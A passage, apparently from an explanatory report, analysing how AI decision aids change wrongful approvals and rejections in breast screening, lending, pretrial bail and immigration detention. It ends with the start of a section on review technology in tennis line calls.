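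MASAI looks better in this respect. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that most of the additional cancers found in MASAI were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes, and interprets this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. This interpretation is reasonable but not conclusive, since a small invasive cancer in an older woman might never have troubled her.

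Later cancer counts are a better test. If AI finds dangerous cancers early, fewer should appear later, first as interval cancers and then in the next screening round. In MASAI, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 at screening and 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so the fall in interval cancers accounts for only about 15% of the extra detections so far. The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, told Allegretto that the team plans to study the next round. If the AI group then has correspondingly fewer cancers, and fewer advanced ones, the extra detections were early finds. If it has as many as the control group, many of the extra detections were probably overdiagnosis.

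If 0.6 of the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 were harmless and the trial reclassified those women as wrongful rejections, specificity would fall from 98.5% to about 98.4%, and sensitivity from 80.5% to 79%. Both changes would be small, even though about 30 women in the AI group would have had cancer treatment they didn't need.

### Why the trials look better than the experiments

In the Nottingham eye-tracking experiment, readers missed far more cancers when the AI had failed to flag them. The live trials have shown no effect this severe. The most obvious reason is that readers have few chances to make this kind of mistake in a real screening programme.

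In PRAIM, the software tagged 154,891 examinations in the AI group as normal, and radiologists found cancer in 20 of them, or about one in 7,700. The true number must be higher, since radiologists will also have missed some cancers in this group. But such mistakes are rare mainly because cancer is rare. In the UCLA study, Transpara missed a quarter of all cancers at its stricter setting, which came to only 1.5 women in 1,000.

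By a rough calculation, the Nottingham effect would change the overall results only a little. Screening found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 in MASAI's control group. With version 1.7 of the software, about 13% of such cancers score below 10, which is 0.65 per 1,000. If low scores made readers miss 45% of these, the same proportional drop as in Nottingham, the programme would detect about 0.3 fewer cancers per 1,000. MASAI's AI group found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 overall than the control group, so the results of the experiment and the trial are compatible.

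PRAIM shows a possible loss of this kind. Radiologists using the AI viewer found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 examinations tagged as normal, compared with 2.3 in the control group, where the viewer didn't display the tags. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36 cancers among these examinations instead of 20. The shortfall of 16 is small next to the 204 cancers found through the safety net, and it's only just larger than chance would readily produce. The groups also weren't randomised, and some control readers had already seen the tags in their list of cases. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the normal tags may "exploit automation bias" to reduce needless recalls. If the tags do make radiologists more willing to clear women, they should have the same effect when a woman has cancer.

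The live programmes also had safeguards that the experiments lacked. PRAIM's radiologists gave a verdict before they saw an alert, so the software couldn't lead them to end their search too soon on those cases. In both Germany and Sweden, more than one radiologist read the examinations that the AI rated most suspicious. The Nottingham readers worked alone and saw the marks from the start.

In the MASAI trial, Lång's team is running the same AI on the control group's mammograms, which will show how radiologists judged low-scoring and high-scoring examinations when they didn't know the scores. The researchers can then check whether AI support leads to fewer needless recalls among low-scoring women and fewer missed cancers among high-scoring ones. They could also test directly whether radiologists who see a low score miss cancers they would otherwise have caught.

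## Lending decisions and the unseen outcomes of refused applicants

Lenders learn of a wrongful approval when the borrower stops paying, but they don't learn of a wrongful rejection, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay. This is called the problem of selective labels, because the lender has an outcome (a "label") only for the applicants it approved. Breast screening programmes, by contrast, eventually learn about many of the cancers they missed.

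Selective labels affect both the training and the evaluation of AI tools. A lender usually trains its model on past loans, so the model learns only from applicants whom loan officers approved and may be least reliable for the kinds of applicants they refused. The default rate on approved loans is the easiest measure of whether the tool has helped, but a lender can often lower that rate just by refusing more people.

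### A lower default rate with more mistakes

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and 200 of them would default if approved. The lender approves 700 of the applicants before it adopts an AI tool, and 600 of a similar 1,000 afterwards.

| | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 700 | 600 |
| Approved and defaulted (wrongful approvals) | 80 | 50 |
| Default rate on approved loans | 11.4% | 8.3% |
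| Approved and repaid | 620 | 550 |
| Refused, but would have repaid (wrongful rejections) | 180 | 250 |
| All errors | 260 | 300 |

The default rate has fallen by more than a quarter, yet the lender makes 40 more mistakes. It knows that it refused 300 people before and 400 afterwards, but not how many in either group would have repaid.

The tool increases the total number of errors but can still reduce their cost to the lender. It prevents 30 wrongful approvals and adds 70 wrongful rejections, so the lender saves money if a default costs more than about 2.3 times as much as losing a good customer. At the five-to-one ratio used earlier, the cost of errors falls from 580 units to 500. However, the 70 additional people who would have repaid and now can't borrow may be worse off.

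The lender can use the table's row of repaid loans to infer how wrongful rejections changed, without knowing their total in either period. In both periods 800 applicants would have repaid, so the fall in repaid loans from 620 to 550 means that wrongful rejections rose by 70. But the lender has to assume that the number who would have repaid was the same in both periods. If a recession meant that only 730 of the second group would have repaid, 550 repaid loans would imply 180 wrongful rejections, the same as before.

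### The loan-specialist experiment

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, avoided the problem of missing outcomes by using only applications that a lender had already approved. They asked 149 loan specialists in the United States, with an average of 12 years' experience, to judge simplified applications from Home Credit, a multinational lender. Each application listed the loan size, the yearly payment, three credit scores, and the applicant's age, income and time in their current job. About two-thirds of the applicants had repaid on time.

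The researchers also trained an AI model on Home Credit's records to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying, from 0 to 100. Each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions, and together they made 7,450. In one condition they saw only the application, and in another they also saw the AI's score. In the other three, they learned only whether the score was above or below a cut-off of 30, 50 or 70.

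| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 68% |
| Application and full score | 70% |
| Application and whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Application and whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Application and whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, so the specialists added little on their own. Following the AI, by approving every applicant with a score above 50, would have been right 82% of the time.

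Dreyfuss and Hoong explain that the specialists did better with less information because they put too much weight on their own reading of the application, which added no information beyond the AI's score. An exact score of 51 is weak encouragement to approve a loan. A message that the score is above 50 could mean 51 or 95, so it is stronger encouragement for someone who tends to discount the AI. This simplified advice, which the researchers call "coarsened", is already common in American mortgage lending. The automated systems of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, for example, sort applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible" and "Refer".

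As the cut-off rose from 30 to 70, the specialists also approved more of the applicants who got a "yes" message and refused fewer of those who got a "no". This is sensible, because a score above 70 is a stronger endorsement than one above 30, and a score below 70 is a weaker warning than one below 30.

But the same applicant can get a different message under each cut-off. Someone with a score of 60 gets a "yes" when the cut-off is 50 and a "no" when it is 70. If both errors are equally bad, this person should get the loan, so the "no" encourages a wrongful rejection. With a cut-off of 30, someone with a score of 40 gets a "yes", which encourages a wrongful approval. Dreyfuss and Hoong don't break down the errors for the cut-offs of 30 and 70, so it isn't clear whether the balance shifted this way.

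Their appendix does give the breakdown for the other three conditions:

| | Wrongful approvals per 1,000 decisions | Wrongful rejections per 1,000 decisions | Share of defaulters approved | Share of good borrowers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application only | 154 | 168 | 44% | 26% |
| Full score | 149 | 152 | 44% | 23% |
| Above or below 50 | 133 | 118 | 41% | 17% |

The cut-off of 50 mainly prevented wrongful rejections. Working alone, the specialists refused slightly more good borrowers than they approved bad ones, and with this cut-off it was the other way round. By the usual formulas, d′ rose from 0.8 to 1.2 and c from 0.26 to 0.36, so they became better at telling good applicants from bad ones and slightly readier to approve. These figures are approximate, because the breakdown covers only about 1,200 of the 1,490 decisions in each AI condition. The appendix uses "false positive"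 in two senses. In the table behind these figures, it means lending to someone who didn't repay, but in the tables that compare men with women, it means refusing someone who did repay.

The full score seems to have had little overall effect on either error because two opposite changes offset each other. The next table groups the errors by the AI's score, including for decisions where the specialist didn't see it. Each cell gives wrongful approvals, then wrongful rejections, per 100 decisions.

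| AI's score | Application only | Full score | Above or below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | 19 and 0 | 13 and 0 | 9 and 0 |
| 34–66 | 20 and 20 | 17 and 26 | 18 and 15 |
| 67–100 | 12 and 18 | 14 and 11 | 11 and 11 |

High scores made specialists more willing to approve, which cut wrongful rejections from 18 to 11. Middling scores made them more cautious than they were with no score, and wrongful rejections rose from 20 to 26. Uncertain predictions caused similar problems in the chest X-ray experiment.

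The specialists earned 10 cents for each correct decision, whether they approved a good borrower or refused a bad one. Real banks don't value the two equally. If a default costs a bank five times as much as a lost customer, then under the cost rule it should approve only people with at least an 83% chance of repaying, so a cut-off of 50 would be far too low. Specialists who preferred a yes-or-no signal to the full score tended to ask for a cut-off above 50. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that this is because they are trained to look for clearly good applicants.

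The experiment also leaves out everyone Home Credit had refused. The researchers argue that this is unlikely to affect their comparison between formats, since including refused applicants would matter only if it changed how specialists respond to a full score relative to a simplified one. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't extend to the error counts. A real lender also sees applicants like those Home Credit turned away. They are probably riskier on average, which creates more opportunities for wrongful approvals, and the AI was not trained on anyone like them.

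Dreyfuss and Hoong have since planned a second experiment, registered as *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), that adapts the AI's advice to each underwriter's past decisions. Their model of the first experiment predicts that a cut-off of 50 would suit 55% of the underwriters, 70 would suit 30%, and 30 would suit the rest. Tailoring the cut-off might raise accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points, but the AI would then give underwriters conflicting advice about whether to approve the same applicant with a score of 60.

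### Field studies of underwriting

In the largest direct comparison of people and software, a major American car-loan company randomly assigned about 2 million applications either to human underwriters or to an automated system that made the decision alone (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, *Rise of the Machines*, 2021). These applications led to about 140,000 loans. Loans the system underwrote were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a 6.8% reduction, and 10.2% more profitable. They also carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher.

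Random assignment gave the people and the machine similar applicants, but they may not have lent to similar borrowers. The machine may have been better at spotting bad risks, or it may just have refused more people, like the lender in the worked example. Counting repaid loans per application would only partly separate these explanations, because about 7% of applications became loans and the company was competing with other lenders. Some applicants who didn't borrow would have been approved but taken a better offer elsewhere, and the machine's higher interest rates may have driven more of them away.

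According to the version published in 2025, people and the machine performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on riskier and more complex ones. The machine may have been better at judging difficult cases, but just being stricter with risky applicants could produce the same pattern.

The evidence is clearer on why people approved some of the bad loans. The company required special permission and a higher interest rate when a high-risk customer wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters who wanted to win business therefore had a reason to favour risky customers just below that threshold, because they could still offer them a competitive rate. After three years, machine-underwritten loans in this range had a default rate about 8 percentage points lower than human-underwritten ones. Jansen and colleagues attribute the gap to a conflict between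 the underwriters' interests and the company's.

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested the effect of giving people more freedom to depart from a model's recommendations. They studied 428 suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. All used Credit2B, a service whose model recommends a credit limit for each customer. In November 2018, a random half of the suppliers gained a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit.

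Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. Suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, moving credit towards customers with lower scores without changing the total amount they lent. Late payments fell even though more credit went to these customers, so the model had probably scored some good customers too low.

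Lending studies rarely find evidence of this kind because, as Costello and colleagues note, most data doesn't show which rejected loans would have been good. In their study, the slider changed how much credit existing customers received, so most still had a payment record to examine. But the researchers couldn't observe outright refusals and had to treat customers who disappeared from the data as if the supplier had turned them down.

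The improvement was mostly among private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model presumably had the least information. Payments got worse among customers with several competing suppliers. Orders also grew much faster for suppliers with the slider, so some may have knowingly accepted more bad debt to gain sales. Two months is a short time to judge either effect, and a "default" here could be a payment only a few days late.

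Automation can also reduce wrongful rejections. Khoei, a researcher at the University of Kentucky, cites a 2024 study by Gao, Yi and Zhang which found that automated underwriting extended credit to high-risk borrowers without making defaults more likely. Even at the same default rate, though, approving more people leads to more defaults. If the lender in the worked example approved 700 people instead of 600 and kept its default rate at 8.3%, it would make about 92 fewer wrongful rejections and 8 more wrongful approvals.

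A Chinese small-business lender found that its AI was refusing too many applicants, although the lender had no data on whether those applicants would have repaid. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that the company let an AI make all its lending decisions from 2021 to mid-2023. A government cap on interest rates then limited the AI's ability to charge risky borrowers more, and the AI rejected so many applicants that the company's growth suffered. The company responded by hiring loan officers to make the final decisions.

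The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the sampled loans that the officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers also lent more than the AI recommended, at lower interest rates and for longer.

These overrides gave the lender valuable evidence of how loans to applicants the AI would have refused turned out. Chen and colleagues found that these loans were less profitable than those that both the AI and the officers approved. A lender should expect riskier loans to earn less, and approving these was still right for the lender if they earned more than its next best use of the funds. The lender can't infer from these loans how the AI's other refusals would have turned out, because the officers picked the applicants they thought most promising.

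The study's main measure also gives little evidence about whom the company should have refused. It compares the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the company would have earned on the AI's terms. The officers' loans did worse on average, by about 0.5% of the amount lent, but slightly better in 52% of cases. When the AI recommended refusing an applicant, the estimate assumes that the company would have lent anyway, at the AI's suggested amount and interest rate. The comparison therefore mostly reflects the size and price of loans.

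In July 2024, the company began to base officers' evaluations equally on the number of loans they approved and the default rate of their loans over the previous 12 months. Chen and colleagues expected this to make officers more conservative. They found that some signs of favouritism weakened, such as poorer results on loans to borrowers from the officer's home town. But they had data only on approved loans, so they couldn't tell how many more good applicants the officers refused, if any.

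### Estimating what refused applicants would have done

Lenders have three main ways to account for the missing outcomes of refused applicants. They can predict those outcomes, lend to some people they would normally refuse, or compare officers who approve different shares of applicants.

This kind of prediction is called reject inference. In its simplest form, the lender fits a model to approved borrowers and uses it to estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid. The lender can also give extra weight to approved borrowers who resemble the refused ones. Dreyfuss and Hoong mention this reweighting as an option for lenders that keep records of the people they turn down.

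Refused applicants may differ from approved ones in ways the records don't show. After the lender in the worked example adopts its tool, it refuses 400 people, of whom 250 would have repaid. If the lender assumed that they would default at the same rate as approved borrowers, it would estimate 367 wrongful rejections. If it instead compared them with approved borrowers who had similar records, and found that 25% of those borrowers defaulted, its estimate would fall to 300. That is still too high, perhaps because the officers refused some people over an evasive answer or a doubtful document that nobody recorded.

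If software refuses everyone below a fixed score, the lender knows exactly why it refused each person, but it has no approved borrowers below that score to compare them with. The model has to extrapolate from safer borrowers to riskier applicants, and the lender has no data of its own to check whether the extrapolation is right.

Some lenders can check whether applicants they refused repaid a loan from another lender. This provides real outcomes, but only for people another lender accepted. The loan terms may also differ, so someone who defaulted on an expensive loan elsewhere might have managed the payments on a cheaper one.

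Experimental approvals avoid most of these assumptions. The lender approves a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse and waits to see who repays. If the lender in the example approved 40 of its 400 refused applicants this way, it could expect about 25 to repay and 15 to default. Because a default costs five times what a repaid loan earns, the test would lose about 50 units, a sixth of the profit on its 600 ordinary loans.

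For that price, the lender would get only a rough answer. The margin of error on 40 loans is about 15 percentage points either way, so its estimate of wrongful rejections could plausibly fall between 190 and 310. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 360 test loans, which is practical only for a much larger lender. A lender can save money by testing only small loans or applicants who narrowly missed approval, but the results may not apply to large loans or riskier applicants.

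A bank can compare its officers' wrongful rejections at no extra cost, because officers already differ in how strict they are. Suppose the bank assigns applications at random, so that a strict officer and a lenient one each see 1,000 similar applicants. The strict officer approves 600, of whom 50 default, and the lenient officer approves 700, of whom 80 default. The lenient officer has made 100 more loans and 70 more of those borrowers have repaid, so the strict officer must have made 70 more wrongful rejections.

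The calculation is the same as in the before-and-after example, but a recession affects both officers equally because they work at the same time. The comparison fails if the bank doesn't assign cases at random. According to Dreyfuss and Hoong, Wells Fargo has defended its credit-scoring algorithm in a lawsuit as a way to send higher-risk applicants to more experienced staff. An experienced officer there might approve fewer people only because that officer's applicants are riskier. The comparison can also mislead if officers offer different interest rates or loan sizes, since these affect who repays.

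Even with random assignment, the bank can't use this method to learn what would have happened to people whom every officer refuses. The lenient officer still turned down 300 applicants, and the bank can't tell from the comparison that 180 of them would have repaid. An AI tool can make this problem worse if it leads all the officers to approve and refuse the same people, because the bank then loses the differences that made the comparison possible.

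## Bail and detention decisions when recommendations changed

Judges who set bail, like lenders, don't see which of their rejections were mistakes. Courts record when a released defendant misses a hearing or commits a crime, and a serious crime may make the news, but needless detention leaves no record of a mistake. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) argues that this imbalance may push decision makers to be harsher than they should be.

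McKay describes a Kentucky judge who set bail at $7,500 in 2018 for a man facing drug, gun and traffic charges. The man couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can say whether he would have appeared in court if released. By contrast, a prosecutor in Milwaukee faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. According to Albright, critics particularly objected that the bail didn't match the man's risk assessment.

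Much of the research on pretrial tools concerns money bail, which a defendant must pay before leaving jail. Here, releasing someone without payment counts as an approval and requiring payment counts as a rejection, although some defendants pay and go home. Most of the tools are simple checklists that add up points.

### Kentucky's new recommendation

From March 2011 to June 2013, court officers in Kentucky scored each defendant with the same 12 questions. For example, a pending case added seven points and a past felony conviction added one. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within 24 hours after the defendant arrived in jail, an officer phoned a judge and described the case. The officer could mention the risk level but not the exact score, and the judge set bail within a few minutes.

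On 8 June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants but made no recommendation for high-risk ones. The scoring stayed the same, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

The law was far more lenient than the judges had been. About 90% of defendants were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only about a third without money bail. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching the judges' existing practice would have covered scores below 4, whereas the law's recommendation covered scores below 14. Either cut-off could have been used with the same predictions, and choosing between them meant deciding how to weigh wrongful approvals against wrongful rejections.

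Albright measured the law's effect in two ways. The first, called difference-in-differences, compares the change among low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change among high-risk ones. Anything that affected all defendants alike, such as crowded jails, should appear in both groups and cancel out. Release without money bail rose by about 16 percentage points more in the low- and moderate-risk group, an increase of about 50% from a starting rate of 31%. It rose clearly at every score from 0 to 13.

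The second comparison is between defendants who scored just below the cut-off of 14 and those who scored just above it. The two groups posed similar risks, but only those below the cut-off received the recommendation. Judges also heard "moderate" for the lower group and "high" for the upper group, and the upper group was more likely to have a felony conviction. Because these differences existed before the law too, Albright subtracted the gap between the groups before the law from the gap after it.

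| Cut-off | What the judge heard differently | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 13 and 14 | "Moderate" or "high", plus the recommendation after the law | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Between 5 and 6 | "Low" or "moderate" | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

The effect in the top row is 12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 percentage points, an increase of about 40% over the 16% rate of lenient bail among defendants just above the cut-off.

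However, the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Part of the 6.2 points might come from judges who had ignored the levels and now started using them. The bottom row of the table helps to estimate how often judges had already used the levels, because the recommendation is the same on both sides of that cut-off. If every judge used them after the law, the ratio of 7.9 to 9.9 suggests that judges had used them in about 80% of cases before it.

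In the other 20%, the difference between "moderate" and "high" was new information. The effect of that label can't have been more than 8.1 points (6.5/0.8), a fifth of which is 1.6 points. Subtracting up to 1.6 points leaves a recommendation effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, which is the 30–40% increase that Albright reports for marginal cases.

That range depends heavily on the 80% figure, which comes from less than three months of data before the law. If judges had used the levels in only half of cases, the bottom of the range would be about zero.

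Another of Albright's tests avoids this weakness by covering only people arrested for misdemeanours (minor offences) who had a risk score of zero, about 7% of all cases. Judges could see that these defendants were low risk without being told. Even so, the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### Reduced blame and other explanations

If recommendations only informed judges about risk, this one should have had little effect, since most judges already knew the risk level and the zero-score cases were obvious. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation let judges share the blame, as described earlier, in this case with the legislature. Albright also cites New York judges who, after a bail reform there, routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

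The Kentucky evidence weakens the information explanation more than it supports the blame explanation. The same pattern would also appear if judges felt they should do what the legislature wanted, or found it easier to follow the recommendation than to give a reason for departing from it.

Albright has become more cautious on this point. In 2024 the paper said that recommendations gave judges "reputational cover", but the current abstract says only that the results are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions". The estimate for marginal cases has also fallen, from 50% in the March 2024 draft to 40% in the November version and 30–40% since April 2025.

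### From lenient bail to actual errors

Albright's study measures how often judges were lenient but doesn't assess whether their decisions were wrong. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the same reform over a longer period and looked at what happened to defendants afterwards.

The Intercept (2020) reports that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the publication. The decline counts slightly against the blame explanation, since the law should have protected judges from blame for as long as it was in force. But Kentucky also switched to a different risk tool in July 2013, which may have contributed to the decline.

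The effect on who left jail was much smaller. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen to 100%. Many of the people who benefited from lenient bail would presumably have paid and gone home under the old system, so the law spared them an unnecessary payment rather than time in jail.

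Stevenson also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased after the law. The reform therefore seems to have added some wrongful approvals while removing wrongful rejections. But it is unknown how many people stayed in jail who would have behaved well if released, so these results don't show the new balance between the two errors.

A separate Kentucky programme released people arrested for low-level offences automatically, without bail. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the programme cut total hours in detention by 43%. The share of people arrested who missed a court date rose by 3.3 percentage points, and the share rearrested rose by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. These figures show both sides of the trade-off more clearly, but they still measure the benefit in hours of detention, some of which would have been served by people who went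 on to miss court.

### The immigration tool that stopped recommending release

In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers decide whether to detain people who may face deportation. They use a risk tool that could recommend detention, recommend release or refer the case to a supervisor until 5 June 2017, when ICE removed the release option. ICE also made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. As a result of these changes, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

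*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions before and after that date and found that releases fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. The comparison assumes that nothing else affecting releases changed abruptly at the same time.

Before the change, officers had overridden well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. This was close to a rule of detaining someone if either the tool recommends it or the officer favors it. Under such a rule, a stricter tool leads directly to more detention.

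Officers became only slightly more willing to override the tool after 5 June, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release. Hausman contrasts this with criminal courts, including one where judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations. ICE officers answer to their supervisors, and Hausman suggests this lack of independence may explain why they followed the tool so closely.

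ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time as its recommendations. An officer who detained someone after 5 June might have been responding to a higher score, the new recommendation or both. Hausman had no group of cases in which only one of them had changed, and so could not measure their effects separately. In Kentucky, the scoring stayed the same, and high-risk defendants, who received no new recommendation, served as a comparison group.

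The change meant about 50 fewer releases for every 1,000 decisions. Detaining any of those 50 people who would have absconded prevented a wrongful approval, while detaining any of the others was a wrongful rejection. Hausman's data can't show how many were in each group.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The best evidence on errors comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers ran what they describe as the first randomised trial of a pretrial risk score in real courtrooms. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the tool, called the Public Safety Assessment. It uses a defendant's age and eight or so facts about their criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail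 or a "signature bond", a signed promise to return.

Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the printout to the judge only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in order of arrival, so whether the judge received the printout was effectively random. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, 948 with the printout and 943 without.

The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group. Anyone who looked only at the overall rate of cash bail would conclude that the judge had ignored the tool. But the counts that Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give for each recommendation show otherwise:

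| Tool's recommendation | Cash bail when the judge didn't see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

The judge became harsher when the tool recommended cash bail and more lenient when it didn't, and the two changes cancelled out. Overall, the judge agreed with the recommendation in roughly three-quarters of cases after seeing it, about 5.6 percentage points more than without seeing it.

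Selective labels make it hard to tell whether these changes made the decisions more accurate, so Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same subtraction that a lender can make with its repaid loans. Because cases were randomly assigned, both groups have about the same share of defendants who would behave well. If the judge gives signature bonds to seven more of these defendants per 1,000 cases in one group than in the other, that group must have seven fewer wrongful rejections per 1,000 cases.

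Imai and colleagues' counts for new crimes illustrate this:

| Per 1,000 cases | Judge alone | Judge with the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime (wrongful approvals) | 224 | 213 | −11 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 524 | 531 | +7 |
| Cash bail, but would have committed no crime (wrongful rejections) | Unknown | Unknown | −7 |

Besides random assignment, the method needs two assumptions. First, the tool must affect defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if the judge mentioned the score in court and the defendant took it as a warning. Second, seeing the tool in some cases must not change how the judge decides the others. A judge who learned from the printouts which facts mattered might apply that lesson to every case, which would hide some of the tool's effect. The researchers used only each person's first arrest to make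 such spillovers less likely.

The changes in the table are small enough to be due to chance. The judge paid attention to the tool but did not become measurably more accurate. Using slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in wrongful approvals, wrongful rejections or their total for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes.

The researchers also asked how the tool would have done on its own, which no group in the trial tested directly. When the tool and the judge agree, they make the same errors. In the group without the printout, the tool and the judge disagreed in 284 cases. In 195 of these, the tool recommended cash but the judge gave a signature bond, so the outcome is known. The outcome is uncertain only in the other 89, where the tool recommended a signature bond but the judge required cash. The researchers therefore calculated the best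 and worst results the tool could have had.

A rough version of the calculation for violent crime shows why the tool does badly. About 95% of defendants with signature bonds in that group committed no violent crime. If the same was true of the 195, the tool would have wrongly demanded cash from about 185 of them. Even if the judge was wrong about all 89 of the others, the tool alone would still have made nearly 100 more wrongful rejections than the judge. (The 195 were probably riskier than average, which would narrow the gap somewhat.)

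Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone would have produced many more needless demands for cash bail than the judge did. It would also have made significantly more total errors than the judge when the outcome measured was a missed court date or a violent crime. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

These totals give both errors equal weight. Imai and colleagues found that the tool's recommendations could be justified if a community considers a new crime sufficiently worse than needless bail. The errors may also come more from the formula that turns scores into recommendations than from the scores themselves. The formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge alone required it in 25%, so a formula with a higher threshold might have made fewer errors with the same scores.

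The researchers also define errors narrowly. They count cash bail as correct whenever the defendant would have offended on a signature bond, even if bail did not prevent the offense. In the group without the printout, 53 of the 238 people given cash bail committed a new crime.

The analysis covers only the first 12 months of a 30-month trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method ahead of the final results. It is still consistent with the wider literature. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Kentucky had a larger increase in lenient bail, but its increase in actual releases was modest at most.

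### When judges override the tool

In Dane County, the judge did better than the tool would have done alone. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found nearly the opposite in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first in the country to adopt a pretrial risk tool. When they overrode the tool, 90% of the judges there did worse than it would have done, and nearly 70% could have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

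The two studies' results don't contradict each other, because the studies measured different things and covered different places, judges and tools. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the tool at the threshold its formula set, which was harsher than the judge's. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in threshold by comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge releases 70% of defendants, the tool also releases 70%, starting with those with the lowest scores. Any difference in misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) then reflects how well each can tell good risks from bad ones.

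To make this comparison, Angelova and colleagues needed to estimate how people the judges had detained would have behaved if released. The court assigns judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Among defendants below a given risk score, the researchers looked at how misconduct varied with the share of people a judge released, then extended the trend to a judge who would release everyone. Unlike a comparison of strict and lenient loan officers, this method also estimates outcomes for people whom even the most lenient judge detained. Those estimates depend on the shape of the trend, but the researchers got similar results with several shapes, and also when they stopped at the most lenient judge and calculated bounds for everyone else.

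On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. Because the comparison keeps the release rate fixed, every additional wrongful approval comes with an additional wrongful rejection. If a city released 700 of 1,000 defendants, the overrides would lead to about 17 more releases that end in misconduct, and about 17 people who would have behaved well would stay in jail instead. The Kentucky study, by contrast, shows how far judges moved towards release but not whether they chose the right people.

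The other 10% of judges beat the tool. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and overrode the tool about as often, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, none of which the tool considers. The less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. A rule against overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of this 10%.

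The less skilled judges also reacted more strongly to hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Afterwards, they became much more likely to detain unrelated defendants with low risk scores. Angelova and colleagues found no sign that this made them better at choosing whom to release, and they regard the earlier arrest as largely uninformative about the new defendants. They describe their evidence on the causes of judges' mistakes as suggestive, but it is what one would expect if judges adjust their thresholds in response to wrongful releases, the only kind of mistake they see.

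## Line calls in tennis and ball-strike calls in baseball

Cameras in tennis and baseball record where each ball went, whatever the official called and whether or not a player objected. Researchers therefore have the right answer for every decision, which bail and lending records do not provide, and can count both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections.

In both tennis and baseball, a player may challenge a call after an official has made it, and the tool's ruling is then final. If officials begin to call differently, they may be reacting to the prospect of correction or to past corrections.

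### Tennis officials called more close balls in

Men's professional tennis players could first challenge calls in March 2006, but Hawk-Eye had already been recording matches at some tournaments. The November 2026 version of the study by Almog and colleagues covers 698 matches from 2005 to 2008, including 109 at tournaments where players couldn't yet challenge calls.

Hawk-Eye's records show where a ball bounced but not what the officials called, so the researchers inferred the calls from what happened next. If a player hit the ball out and still won the point, the officials must have called it in. If a player hit a second serve after a first serve that landed in, they must have called the first one out. For successful challenges, the researchers used the tour's records to recover the original call.

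With review, wrong "in" calls (wrongful approvals) became more common close to the line and wrong "out" calls (wrongful rejections) less common:

| Where the ball landed | Wrong call | Change in error rate with review (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
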